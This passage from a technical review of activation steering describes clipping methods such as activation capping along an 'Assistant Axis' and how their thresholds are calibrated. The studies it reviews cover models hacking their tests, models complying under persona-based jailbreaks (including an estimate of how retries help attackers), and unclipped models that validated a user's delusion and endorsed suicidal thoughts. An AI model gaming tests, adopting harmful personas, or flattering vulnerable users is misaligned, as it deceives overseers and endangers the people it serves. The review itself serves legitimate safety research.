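This works as long as α is at least as large as the biggest shortfall, since g cannot exceed 1.

Unlike clipping, gated steering can use different directions for the condition and the push. This is a clear advantage when the direction that detects a situation is no use for control, as with the invented place names.

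In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the projection is a good basis for choosing which tokens to steer. They built a direction from sparse-autoencoder features and fixed the share of tokens each method could steer. Every method added the same vector at the same strength, so only the choice of tokens differed. Their simplest gate, CFP, steers tokens whose projection on the desired behaviour is below a threshold.

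They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reduce toxic text or to produce text expressing fear or sadness. CFP and their more elaborate gate both changed behaviour more than random selection did in all six combinations of model and aim. When only a few tokens could be steered, the effect was two to three times as large.

The text also stayed more fluent. The table gives the perplexity of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions when the researchers steered it away from toxicity.

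| Tokens steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| About half, chosen at random | 30.2 |
| About half, chosen by low projection (CFP) | 24.5 |
| All | 41.2 |

This is good evidence for one half of clipping, leaving activations alone when their projection is already acceptable. It provides little evidence about the other half, moving the other activations exactly to the edge of the band, because the push had a fixed size. The researchers also restored each activation's length and limited its projection after the push. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a gated push without these two steps might have done more damage.

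### Steering by feedback

Clipping considers only the current token's projection, so it does nothing when projections stay just above the floor for 500 tokens, even if their average has fallen well below normal. *Feedback-controlled steering* can respond to such a trend because it keeps a record of how far recent tokens have been from a target.

CLABS, the more elaborate gate from Eshraghi and colleagues, works in this way. At each token t, it computes the error e, which is the target minus the current projection, with both measured in standard deviations. It also updates a running average of past errors,

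ē_t = (1 − β)ē_{t−1} + βe_t,

where a smaller β means a longer memory. The probability of steering the token is then

q_t = clip(q₀ + k₁e_t + k₂ē_t, 0, 1),

where q₀ is a base rate and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the gate reacts to the current error and to the average. Clipping appears in this formula too, but here it only keeps a probability between 0 and 1.

In an example with q₀ = 0.2, k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the average error starts at zero. A token one standard deviation below the target raises the average error to 0.5, and the probability of steering is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the next token is equally low, the average rises to 0.75 and the probability to 0.7. The two tokens have the same projection but different chances of being corrected, which cannot happen with clipping.

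When the gate steered about half of the tokens, it produced 89–92% of the change in emotion that came from steering all of them. Its advantage over CFP was largest when few tokens could be steered. When about half could be steered, the two were nearly equal in fluency, with perplexities of 23.9 and 24.5, so memory seems to add less than choosing tokens by projection.

Feedback is also less exact than clipping. Using a simplified linear model of how steering one token affects the next, Eshraghi and colleagues found that stronger feedback brings the average projection closer to the target but generally not all the way, because past errors gradually lose their effect on the gate. Clipping moves an out-of-band projection to the edge of the band immediately at the layer where it acts.

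Feedback can also set the steering strength rather than the timing. According to Eshraghi and colleagues, PID Steering adjusts the strength at every token, using errors accumulated across layers. This might help when later layers undo part of a correction, which is also the reason for clipping at several layers.

### Rotating towards a direction

Vu and Nguyen change an activation's angle instead of its projection. Their method, Angular Steering, works in a fixed plane that contains the steering direction v and a second direction u at right angles to it. They obtain the second direction from the way the steering direction varies between layers. The method takes the part of the activation that lies in this plane, which has some length r, and turns it to a chosen angle θ from v. The new part is

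r(cos θ · v + sin θ · u),

and everything outside the plane stays the same.

Suppose the three activations with projections −1, 4 and 9 all have a component of 3 along u. Their lengths in the plane are 3.16, 5 and 9.49. After rotation to 60°, their projections are these lengths times cos 60° = 0.5, which gives 1.58, 2.5 and 4.74. Rotation also changes the components along u from 3 to 2.74, 4.33 and 8.22, whereas clipping would have left them at 3.

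The new projection depends on the activation's length in the plane, not on its old projection, so an activation at −9 would end up at 4.74, the same as the one at 9. Rotation to a fixed angle is the angular counterpart of pinning, since it gives every token the same angle and keeps only the length.

In tests on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating the activations through the full circle took the models from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B refused to create a hoax website meant to cause panic at 20°, but began to write one at 200°. Rotating the activations in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models.

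Vu and Nguyen also tried an adaptive version that rotates an activation only if its projection on v is positive. The text stayed closer to normal perplexity than with unconditional rotation, which often made the two smallest models incoherent. This agrees with the results on gating, where the condition also determines only whether to act. An angular version of clipping would also limit how far an activation turns, stopping it at the nearest permitted angle.

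### Earlier methods with the same geometry

The idea of making the smallest correction that satisfies a threshold is older than activation capping. Cheng and colleagues used it in LiSeCo, which controls text generation with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. Hedström and colleagues used the same idea in MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), with a probe that estimates the model's errors.

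A short calculation shows how close this is to clipping. Suppose that a probe computes the score w · h + k and converts it to the probability of unwanted text with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The probability is at most q when the score is at most ln(q/(1 − q)). Dividing by the length of w turns this into a limit on the projection along the unit vector v = w/‖w‖:

v · h ≤ b, where b = (ln(q/(1 − q)) − k)/‖w‖.

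Capping at b is the smallest correction that satisfies this limit. For example, if w = (3, 4) and k = −30, then v = (0.6, 0.8), and limiting the probability to at most 50% gives b = 6. Lowering the limit to 10% reduces b to 5.56.

The methods differ in where they get the direction and the threshold. This method gets both from a trained probe and states the threshold as a probability, whereas activation capping uses a difference in means as the direction and sets the threshold on the projection itself. A probability is easier to interpret, but it is only as reliable as the probe. Activation capping is therefore new mainly in its choice of direction and its application to a model's persona, and much less in its formula.

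### Clipping every neuron separately

"Clipping" can also mean limiting each entry of an activation separately. ReAct, a method by Sun and colleagues for detecting inputs unlike a network's training data, replaces every entry hᵢ, often called a neuron, with min(hᵢ, c), so no entry can exceed c.

Limits on separate entries confine the activation to a box, whereas a band along one direction confines it to a slab. Neither implies the other. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), a band from 2 to 6 and an upper limit of 5 on each entry:

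- The activation (5, 5) satisfies the limit on each entry, but its projection is 7, above the band.
- The activation (9, −2) has a projection of 3.8, inside the band, but its first entry exceeds 5. Limiting that entry gives (5, −2), whose projection of 1.4 is now below the band.

The box also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream, whereas the slab would simply rotate with v.

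This seems to favour clipping along a direction, but Fereidouni and colleagues found that acting on separate neurons can help. Their method gates each entry of the steering vector, changing a neuron only if it reliably distinguishes wanted from unwanted examples and its current value is more typical of the unwanted ones. On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5%. Adding the neuron gates lowered it to 0.5% within the same limit on lost capability.

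These gates switch on a push rather than clip activations, so the result does not test ReAct's operation on language models. It does suggest that a single projection can miss useful information about which parts of an activation need correcting. Repeating the experiment in randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the benefit depends on checking individual neurons or just on making many separate checks.

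## Choosing the band, the layers and the tokens

The clipping formula works with any band, at any layer and on any token, so someone has to choose all three. Calibration means making these choices from measurements, usually in five steps:

1. Collect activations from normal text and from text that shows the unwanted behaviour. Compute their projections at each layer, using that layer's own unit direction.
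2. Plot the two sets of projections together to see how much they overlap.
3. Pick several candidate values for the edge of the band.
4. Run the model with each candidate at different layers or ranges of layers.
5. Measure the unwanted behaviour and the model's general ability in every run, and choose the setting with the best combination.

The examples used for these steps should be different from those that produced the direction. A difference in means separates the examples it was computed from better than new ones, so a threshold based on those original examples would look safer than it is. Meek and colleagues, for example, had 42 transcripts in which a model hacked its tests. They computed directions from 24, chose the layer and thresholds with 8, and kept the tasks from the other 10 for the final test.

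### What moving the edge costs

Suppose an unwanted behaviour lowers projections, so the band needs a floor. In this invented example, projections follow a bell curve for both normal and unwanted text. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2 for tokens from normal text, compared with 5 and 3 for tokens from unwanted text.

| Floor | Normal tokens altered | Unwanted tokens altered | Average correction, normal | Average correction, unwanted |
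|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 63% | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 16% | 84% | 0.17 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 0.80 | 5.1 |

*The averages count unaltered tokens as zero.*

No floor completely separates the unwanted tokens from the normal ones. Raising the floor from 8 to 10 catches another 11% of the unwanted tokens, but it also alters another 34% of the normal ones and makes the average disturbance to normal text almost five times as large.

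The higher floor may still be the better choice, because the floor also determines where the corrected tokens end up. A floor at 8 leaves them one standard deviation below the normal average, which may not be enough to change the model's behaviour, while a floor at 10 moves them to the average. The value that best separates the two sets (about 7.5 here, if both are equally common) may therefore not be the best floor.

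Unwanted text is usually rare, so most of the tokens a floor alters can be normal even when the percentages look good. If 1 token in 100 is unwanted, a floor at 8 alters about 19 normal tokens for every unwanted one. These false alarms do fairly little harm because most of the normal tokens are only slightly below the floor. They need an average correction of about 1, compared with nearly 4 for the unwanted tokens.

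Meek and colleagues compare their settings by the average Mahalanobis length of the correction over all tokens, including those that clipping leaves unchanged. This is a version of the measure in the last two columns. We can only tell whether such a disturbance matters by running the model.

### The calibration of activation capping

Lu and colleagues calibrated activation capping on 912,000 responses that they had already generated to study each model's personas. The model answered as the default assistant in some responses and took on different identities in others. They computed the projections of these responses and tried setting the floor at their 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

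They combined each floor with different ranges of adjacent layers:

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Number of adjacent layers tried | 4, 8 or 16 | 8, 16 or 24 |
| Spacing between the centres of the ranges | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| Layers chosen | 46–53 | 56–71 |
| Floor chosen | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

They measured harm with 1,100 prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by giving the model another persona. They measured ability with 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general-knowledge questions, 1,000 mathematics problems and 171 emotional-intelligence tests. They included the emotional-intelligence tests because they suspected that clipping might weaken softer skills.

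They then looked for settings on the *Pareto frontier*, where no alternative reduces harm without also reducing ability, or improves ability without also increasing harm. The chosen settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss of measured ability.

The ability score was the sum of the percentage changes on the four benchmarks. A sum can hide a loss in one skill, since a 5% loss in emotional intelligence and a 5% gain in mathematics add up to zero. It also gives the 171 emotional-intelligence tests the same weight as the 1,400 knowledge questions, although a score from fewer items is noisier. Someone who wants to protect a particular skill would do better to limit how far its score may fall.

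Lu and colleagues report their final results on the same prompts and benchmarks that they used to choose the settings. They had 12 combinations of floor and width to choose from at each depth, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how good the chosen one is. With 1,100 prompts, this effect should be small compared with a 60% reduction, but it could easily account for the slight improvements on some benchmarks. They also tried the chosen settings on separate conversations, a useful check that covers only a few cases.

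Differences this small can also come from the software that runs the model. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues switched to a faster library, vLLM, and benchmark scores were consistently 2–3% lower than with their previous library. A comparison between clipped and unclipped runs is therefore fair only if both use the same software.

A setting that works for one model may not suit another. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations also severely affected behaviours they were not meant to change. This is a strong reason to measure harm and ability together each time, even if a setting was safe elsewhere.

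### One layer or several

Lu and colleagues had to clip at several layers to get useful effects, but the widest ranges they tried were not the best. The ranges they chose cover 12.5% of Qwen's layers and 20% of Llama's, in the middle to late part of each model.

Each layer of such a range is difficult to calibrate on its own because the percentiles come from unclipped activations. Once clipping starts at layer 46, the activations that reach layer 47 have already changed, so the floor there no longer clips the share of tokens that its percentile implies. Testing whole ranges, as Lu and colleagues did, takes this into account.

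Meek and colleagues clipped at only one layer and still greatly reduced reward hacking in Qwen 3.5 27B, so not every direction needs several layers. The two experiments used different models, behaviours and thresholds, and neither shows why one layer was enough for Meek and colleagues but not in the other experiment.

They also used less compute to choose their layer. They computed a direction at every fourth layer, from 3 to 63, and measured how well the projections separated reasoning passages in which the model hacked from those in which it declined to. Their measure was the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hacking passage has a higher projection than a randomly chosen declining one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, the corresponding probability that a normal token has a higher projection than an unwanted one is 0.92.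 Layer 35 had the highest AUROC, so they used it for all their steering methods.

Choosing a layer by AUROC finds the best one for detecting the behaviour, which may not be the best one for changing it. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing layers based on how the model behaved under clipping. That would have been slow for Meek and colleagues, because each transcript took about three hours on a high-end GPU. Testing a single threshold at all 16 candidate layers on the eight validation tasks would have taken about 384 hours. A reasonable compromise would be to shortlist a few layers by AUROC and run the model with clipping only at those.

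### Which end the 25th percentile starts from

Lu and colleagues chose the 25th percentile as the floor and write that the default assistant's mean response lies approximately there. This seems inconsistent with their finding that the default assistant lies at one extreme among the roles. It was only 0.03 from the end of a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme role averages. Since higher projections mean more Assistant-like activations, one would expect the default assistant near the top of the pool, with far more than a quarter of the responses below it.

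They most likely counted percentiles from the Assistant end, so their 25th percentile would be the 75th in the usual sense, a floor with three quarters of the pool below it. An appendix supports this reading because it describes the 1st percentile as a stricter setting than the 25th. If they had counted from the low end, a floor at the 1st percentile would be the most lenient of the four, because 99% of the responses would already be above it.

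The documentation for safety-research's *assistant axis*, the published code for the method, is also consistent with this. It describes higher projections as more Assistant-like, but activation capping as preventing activations from exceeding a threshold. Both can be true if the code clips along the reversed direction, −v, because a cap at the 25th percentile of the projections on −v is the same as a floor at the 75th percentile of the projections on v.

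The usual way of counting would also require a very strange pool. The 275 roles contributed 1,200 responses each, or 330,000 of the pool's 912,000. If only 25% of the pool, or 228,000 responses, were less Assistant-like than the average default response, at least 102,000 role-play responses would have to be more Assistant-like than that average, even if all 228,000 were role-play.

The default assistant is at the extreme in the comparison with roles, yet a quarter of the pool lies beyond it. One reason is that the comparison used averages, whereas the percentiles describe individual responses, which vary more. For example, if role averages had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the default average were 10, fewer than 1% of role averages would exceed the default. If individual responses also varied around their role's average with a standard deviation of 4, about 13% of them would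 exceed 10.

The pool also seems to contain many responses that involve no role. Lu and colleagues describe it in the same appendix as role and trait responses, and they studied 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", with instructions both to show each trait and to avoid it. At 1,200 responses per trait for each kind of instruction, the traits would add 576,000 responses, bringing the total with roles to 906,000, close to the reported figure. A model told to be calm, or to avoid being flippant, may well sound more like an assistant than it does by default.

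It is also unclear whether they divided the axis by its length, as their formula requires. If they did not, and their axis was as long as the one Yoo and colleagues measured for Qwen, the formula would overshoot so far that it would almost certainly wreck the model's answers. The benchmark scores did not fall, so the code that produced them very probably used a unit vector.

Neither point is certain, because the paper's description of the calibration does not specify the counting direction or the normalisation. Anyone who reuses the published thresholds should check both by measuring the vector's length and projecting some default responses onto it. If the floor is where Lu and colleagues say it is, the average projection should be close to it.

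The chosen floor is near the default average, like the floor at 10 in the invented example, which altered half of the normal tokens. Activation capping at this setting therefore probably makes many small corrections to ordinary assistant text, rather than acting only when something goes wrong. The benchmark results suggest that these corrections do little damage.

### Single tokens or averages

Clipping acts on each token separately, but researchers often calibrate the band with averages over tokens. Lu and colleagues' calibration has as many projections as responses, so each response probably contributed one average. They also average over all the tokens in a turn when they plot how a model's persona changes during a conversation.

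Individual tokens vary more than response averages, so a threshold set at a percentile of the averages clips a different share of tokens than that percentile suggests. For example, if response averages have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a floor at 8 is below about 98% of them. But if individual tokens have a standard deviation of 4, the same floor clips about 31% of tokens. Estimates of how often clipping will act should therefore be based on token counts.

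Averages can also hide the spikes that a cap would clip. For example, two passages of 20 tokens can both have an average projection of 2. In the first, every token has a projection of 2. In the second, 19 tokens have a projection of 1 and the last has a projection of 21. A cap at 6 leaves the first passage unchanged but lowers the last token's projection in the second by 15.

Meek and colleagues tested whether spikes or averages better predict reward hacking. They tried to predict from the model's reasoning just before a tool call whether that call would be an edit that hacked the tests. They computed the average and highest projections on their hacking direction over the last stretch of reasoning tokens. They then added these one at a time to a simple predictor that already used the number of turns so far, how much the model had reasoned before and how often it had submitted an answer.

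The highest projection was consistently more informative than the average. This supports a cap that acts on single tokens. However, the evidence comes from about 40 transcripts of one model, and another model labelled which edits were hacks. A spike can also mean that the model has already decided to hack, in which case removing the spike might not change the decision.

The result may not carry over to a model's persona either. Persona drift can develop over many turns, so a small but lasting fall in the average might matter more than a few low tokens. Lu and colleagues did not compare the two.

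A threshold meant to catch only spikes will still clip some normal tokens in a long text. In the invented example, a floor at 4 is three standard deviations below the normal average, and only 0.13% of normal tokens fall below it. That is about 3 tokens in a 2,000-token answer, but 108 in an 80,000-token transcript, roughly the usual length in Meek and colleagues' experiments. Most of the corrections would be small, but an alarm that went off at every crossing would be of little use.

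Another choice is whether to clip the prompt. Lu and colleagues clipped every token, including those in the user's messages, while Meek and colleagues clipped only the reasoning that the model generated. Clipping the prompt changes how the model represents the user's request, which may help if the request itself draws the model out of character. But activation lengths vary much more among prompt tokens than among generated ones, and Lu and colleagues built their axis from response tokens. A floor that suits responses may therefore cause large and unnecessary corrections to the prompt. It would be safer to set separate thresholds for the prompt and the response, or to test whether clipping the prompt improves the results.

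### Thresholds in new domains and languages

A threshold depends on the text used to choose it. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming tasks to ordinary written questions, they kept most of their directions, but the projections were distributed differently, so they set aside 91 of their 400 new examples to choose thresholds again. For the direction associated with the model's written rules, the highest floor they report for programming is 16.5, and the floor they report for the written questions is 40.

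Language can change both the threshold and the direction. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the Assistant Axis of Qwen 3 32B for each of 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions from the original study. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Chance differences between runs explain only a small part of this. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had 0.886. Similarity to English was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, though Chinese was an exception (0.621). GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so poor translations may explain some of the difference in the rarer languages.

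The cosine between the English axis and another language's axis is the fraction of a correction along the English axis that carries over to the other. At layer 32, moving an activation by 10 along the English axis raises its projection on the Spanish axis by 9.1, but its projection on the Swahili axis by only 3.8. In later layers, where activation capping is applied, the axes of less common languages are closer to the English one, so less of the correction would be lost.

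Yoo and colleagues then compared the English floor at layers 46–53 with each language's default state, which is the model's average activation when it answers in that language without a role. Only the English default state was above the floor. The other 30 were below it, generally furthest for languages with little web text. A floor meant to correct departures from the assistant persona would therefore also change the model's ordinary activations in these languages.

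In the worst case, nearly all tokens in a language have projections below the English floor, and clipping becomes pinning because it raises them to the same value and removes their variation along the axis. Pinning made text more repetitive in Liu and Honavar's experiments, so a badly placed floor might do the same. Clipping can still change a language whose default state is above the floor, because the default state is an average and many individual tokens may fall below the floor.

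It is unknown whether any of this harms the model's answers, because Yoo and colleagues measured where activations lie but did not generate text with activation capping in any language. They tested additive steering in nine languages, on requests that told the model to play an amoral character. When they steered towards the assistant, each language's own axis reduced harmful answers slightly more than the English axis did, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. With strong steering, the two axes worked about equally well.

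This suggests that the English direction is still quite useful in other languages, and that recalibrating the threshold is more urgent than rebuilding the direction. It is also easier, because measuring the default state in a new language requires only a set of ordinary answers, while rebuilding the direction also requires role-play and a reliable way to judge it.

Recalibration may still leave a worse trade-off in some languages. For eight of the nine languages, Yoo and colleagues measured the distance along the English axis between the model's default state in that language and its seriously harmful answers. The average distance was 12.7 in the languages with the most web text and 7.6 in those with the least. As a share of each language's average activation length, the distances were 8.0% and 5.7%. Each group has only two or three languages, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

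If the gap is narrower and the spread is similar, normal and harmful projections overlap more in these languages. In the invented example, if the unwanted average moved from 5 to 7, a floor at 8 would still alter 16% of normal tokens but would catch only 63% of the unwanted ones instead of 84%. Catching 84% again would require a floor at 10, which would alter half of the normal tokens.

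## Holding a chat model in its assistant persona

Activation capping came out of a study of the characters a chat model can play. Developers first train a language model on many kinds of text, so it learns to write in many people's voices, and then train it to answer as one helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where this assistant lies among the other characters in activation space, whether models move away from it during conversations, and whether clipping activations can prevent that. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but tested clipping only on Qwen and Llama.

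### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers began with 275 roles, which they listed with the help of another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some are ordinary occupations, such as consultant or engineer, and others are stranger, such as ghost or hive. Each role had five system prompts that told the model to play it. The researchers asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

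They collected 1,200 responses from the default assistant in the same way, using four system prompts that told the model to be itself and one run with no system prompt. They then computed the axis in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, labelled each role-play response. The model could be playing the role fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all.
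2. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the responses with the same role and label. The result is a *role vector*. They kept a vector only if it came from at least ten responses.
3. At every layer, they averaged the role vectors for full role-play and subtracted the result from the average default activation.

Averaging over many roles largely cancels what is specific to any one role, such as a ghost or an economist, and leaves the differences from the default assistant that the roles share.

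Lu and colleagues also found a similar direction by applying *principal component analysis* to the role vectors alone, without the default assistant. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and analysts. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model. So the default assistant differs from the average role along roughly the same direction as the roles differ most from one another.

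They still recommend the difference in means, because the main direction can represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the default assistant was not at either end of that direction. Clipping along the main direction also reduced harmful answers less than clipping along the Assistant Axis.

The axis captures only a small part of what a model represents. In 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, all the components of the role analysis together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

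Yoo and colleagues checked the construction independently. Their English axis for Qwen 3 32B, built from a small subset of the roles and questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. When they instead contrasted the assistant with just five roles from the far end of the axis, the similarity was still 0.831. The direction therefore doesn't depend much on the exact list of roles, and it can be rebuilt with far fewer roles and questions than the original team used.

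### What moving along the axis does

Before clipping activations, Lu and colleagues tested the axis with additive steering at a middle layer. They gave the models roles close to the assistant, such as debugger or lawyer, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger gave its own name and developer. When they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose in any role.

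The axis seems to partly represent helpful human professionals, whom the model learned about before it was trained as an assistant. When steered towards the assistant, the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have had no such training, more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

The researchers also used *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character who would give them. A system prompt might describe a bitter tutor who now helps students cheat, followed by a question about cheating. The researchers sampled 1,100 pairs of system prompt and question, covering 44 categories of harm. Another model, DeepSeek V3, judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

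Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much less common, mostly without outright refusals. When Llama played a violent eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Some answers missed the point of the question. Qwen, playing a hacker who wanted to avoid detection, recommended strong passwords and regular software updates. A judge would rightly call that answer harmless, but it suggests that steering can make a model worse at following instructions.

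In the nine-language test by Yoo and colleagues, steering towards the assistant persona reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. This supports the claim that the axis affects behaviour, but the test did not involve clipping.

### Drift in simulated conversations

In a jailbreak, the user asks the model to change character. Lu and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model's character changes when nobody asks for it, so they had other models play the user in long conversations. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four subjects, they wrote five fictional users and generated 20 topics per user, then ran the resulting 100 conversations for up to 15 turns. They did this for all three models, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each playing the user, for about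 3,600 conversations in total.

Each turn was measured by averaging the activations over the model's response and projecting the result onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the projection generally stayed near the default assistant's. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it fell much lower for every model and every simulated user. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users requested particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophical ones.

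The simulated users may have produced more drift than real ones would, because they were instructed to evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model. All four subjects had this instruction, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the amount of drift may not carry over to ordinary use. Conversations could also end early, and the researchers kept any turn that at least ten conversations had reached. Part of a trend at late turns could therefore come from which conversations lasted that long.

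### Does the latest message or the whole history matter?

Lu and colleagues next examined which user messages came before a low projection. Messages tended to lower the projection when they pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded descriptions of its experience, asked for a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. How-to and technical questions, well-defined tasks and requests for edits kept it high.

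To measure this, they converted about 15,000 user messages per model into *embeddings*, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a linear regression. The latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variance in the next response's projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the projection had moved since the previous response. They conclude that a model's projection depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous projection.

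The low figure for movement is less informative than it looks. Suppose that the latest message completely determined the position, and that the positions at successive turns had equal variance and a correlation of r. The new position alone would then explain a share of

(1 − r)/2

of the variance in movement. That is 50% if successive positions are unrelated, and 10% if their correlation is 0.8. Users usually stay on one subject, so a high correlation is likely. A figure of 10% is therefore about what one would expect even if history had no effect at all.

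The high figure for position is also ambiguous. Nearly all messages in a therapy-like conversation sound like therapy, so an embedding that captured only the subject would predict a low projection, even if the projection had fallen gradually over many turns. The researchers also point out that each user message depends on the conversation before it. Sending the same message at the start of a new conversation and at turn 15 of an existing one would show whether the low projection comes from the message itself or from the earlier turns.

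One of their conversations does support the idea that recent messages matter. The user told Qwen, in a jailbreak prompt, to act as a broker of insider information, and Qwen's projection dropped. When the user moved on to ordinary questions about researching investments, the projection gradually returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. If this is typical, the persona can recover on its own, and clipping matters most while the conversation is pulling the model away from it.

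### Coding sessions may be less stable than they look

The coding conversations in this study were short chats. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 much longer ones from people's real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied sessions at different points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

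In 17 of the 23 models tested on one representative session, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. A model that would normally deny having preferences might choose Python without hesitation after the real session. The change often appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 points lower after a single step, but Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drop within 1,500 steps.

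These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues measured how it answered personal questions afterwards. A model could stay close to the assistant persona while writing code and still describe itself differently when asked. Having a favourite programming language is also harmless, but a stable projection during a task doesn't guarantee that the model would answer every other question in its default character.

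### How much harm clipping prevented

For the main test of activation capping, Lu and colleagues reused the 1,100 jailbreak prompts. With the floor and layers they had chosen by measuring both harm and ability, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%.

This is a relative reduction. It means that about 60% of the harmful answers disappeared, and not that the harmful rate fell by 60 percentage points. The text of the study gives no absolute rates after clipping, but the rates before clipping show roughly what they must have been:

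| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question without a persona | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| With a persona, no clipping | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| With a persona, after a 60% reduction | 26% | 35% |
| With a persona, after a 50% reduction | 33% | 44% |

*Share of harmful answers. The first two rows are measured ranges across all three models, and the last two are calculated from the second.*

The last row is included because Anthropic, where three of the five researchers work, puts the reduction at "roughly 50%" in its summary of the study. The summary does not explain why its figure differs. With either figure, between a quarter and slightly under half of the jailbreaks would still have worked, which is many times the rate for the same kind of question without a persona.

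This is a large improvement, but it would not stop a determined attacker. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since the model refuses some questions more reliably than others, but retrying would still help the attacker.

The prompts also suit the method unusually well, because they all work by changing the model's persona, which is what the axis measures. The result provides no direct evidence about the many other jailbreaks that do not rely on a character, such as those that hide a request in a code or split it into innocent-looking parts.

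### What happened to the model's abilities

Clipping would be of little use if it prevented harm by making the model worse at everything. The researchers checked this with four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | ±3.4 points |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 | ±2.1 points |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
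| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 | not comparable |

*The last column is the 95% margin for a single score if the model gets 80% of the items right, an assumed figure. EQ-Bench does not score answers simply as right or wrong.*

Lu and colleagues found no overall loss with the chosen settings, but they describe the individual changes only in charts and general terms. Given the margins, this result rules out a serious loss in knowledge or mathematics, though it could easily miss a loss of one or two points. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without clipping would give a more precise estimate than these margins suggest.

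None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing or role-play that the user wants, though these are probably the abilities most at risk. The axis is constructed to point away from role-play, and in the drift analysis, requests for a particular authorial voice lowered the projection. A floor would therefore act on a novelist's request for a bitter narrator as well as on a jailbreak. For example, *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of the assistant and its personas, uses a similar axis, and one of the personas at the end opposite the assistant is Poppy, a talking dog.

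Clipping may have only a mild effect on role-play. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen with clipping still accepted the role of the broker, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is desirable in role-play, but it is only one example. A proper test would give writers' prompts to the clipped and unclipped models and have people compare the stories without knowing which model wrote them.

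The benchmarks also consist of separate short tasks, so their scores would not show whether small changes in each answer add up over a long conversation or a programming task with hundreds of steps.

### Four replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also examined four conversations in which the unclipped models behaved badly: the insider-trading conversation and three involving vulnerable users. A person or another model had played the user in each. The researchers then replayed the conversations with activation capping, sending the same user messages.

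- **Delusion.** A user came to believe that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen was cautious at first but ended up assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. With clipping, it expressed uncertainty about AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.
- **Isolation.** A user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be a permanent companion and missed a possible reference to suicide. With clipping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people.
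- **Suicidal thoughts.** A user became attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea. With clipping, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek other people's support.

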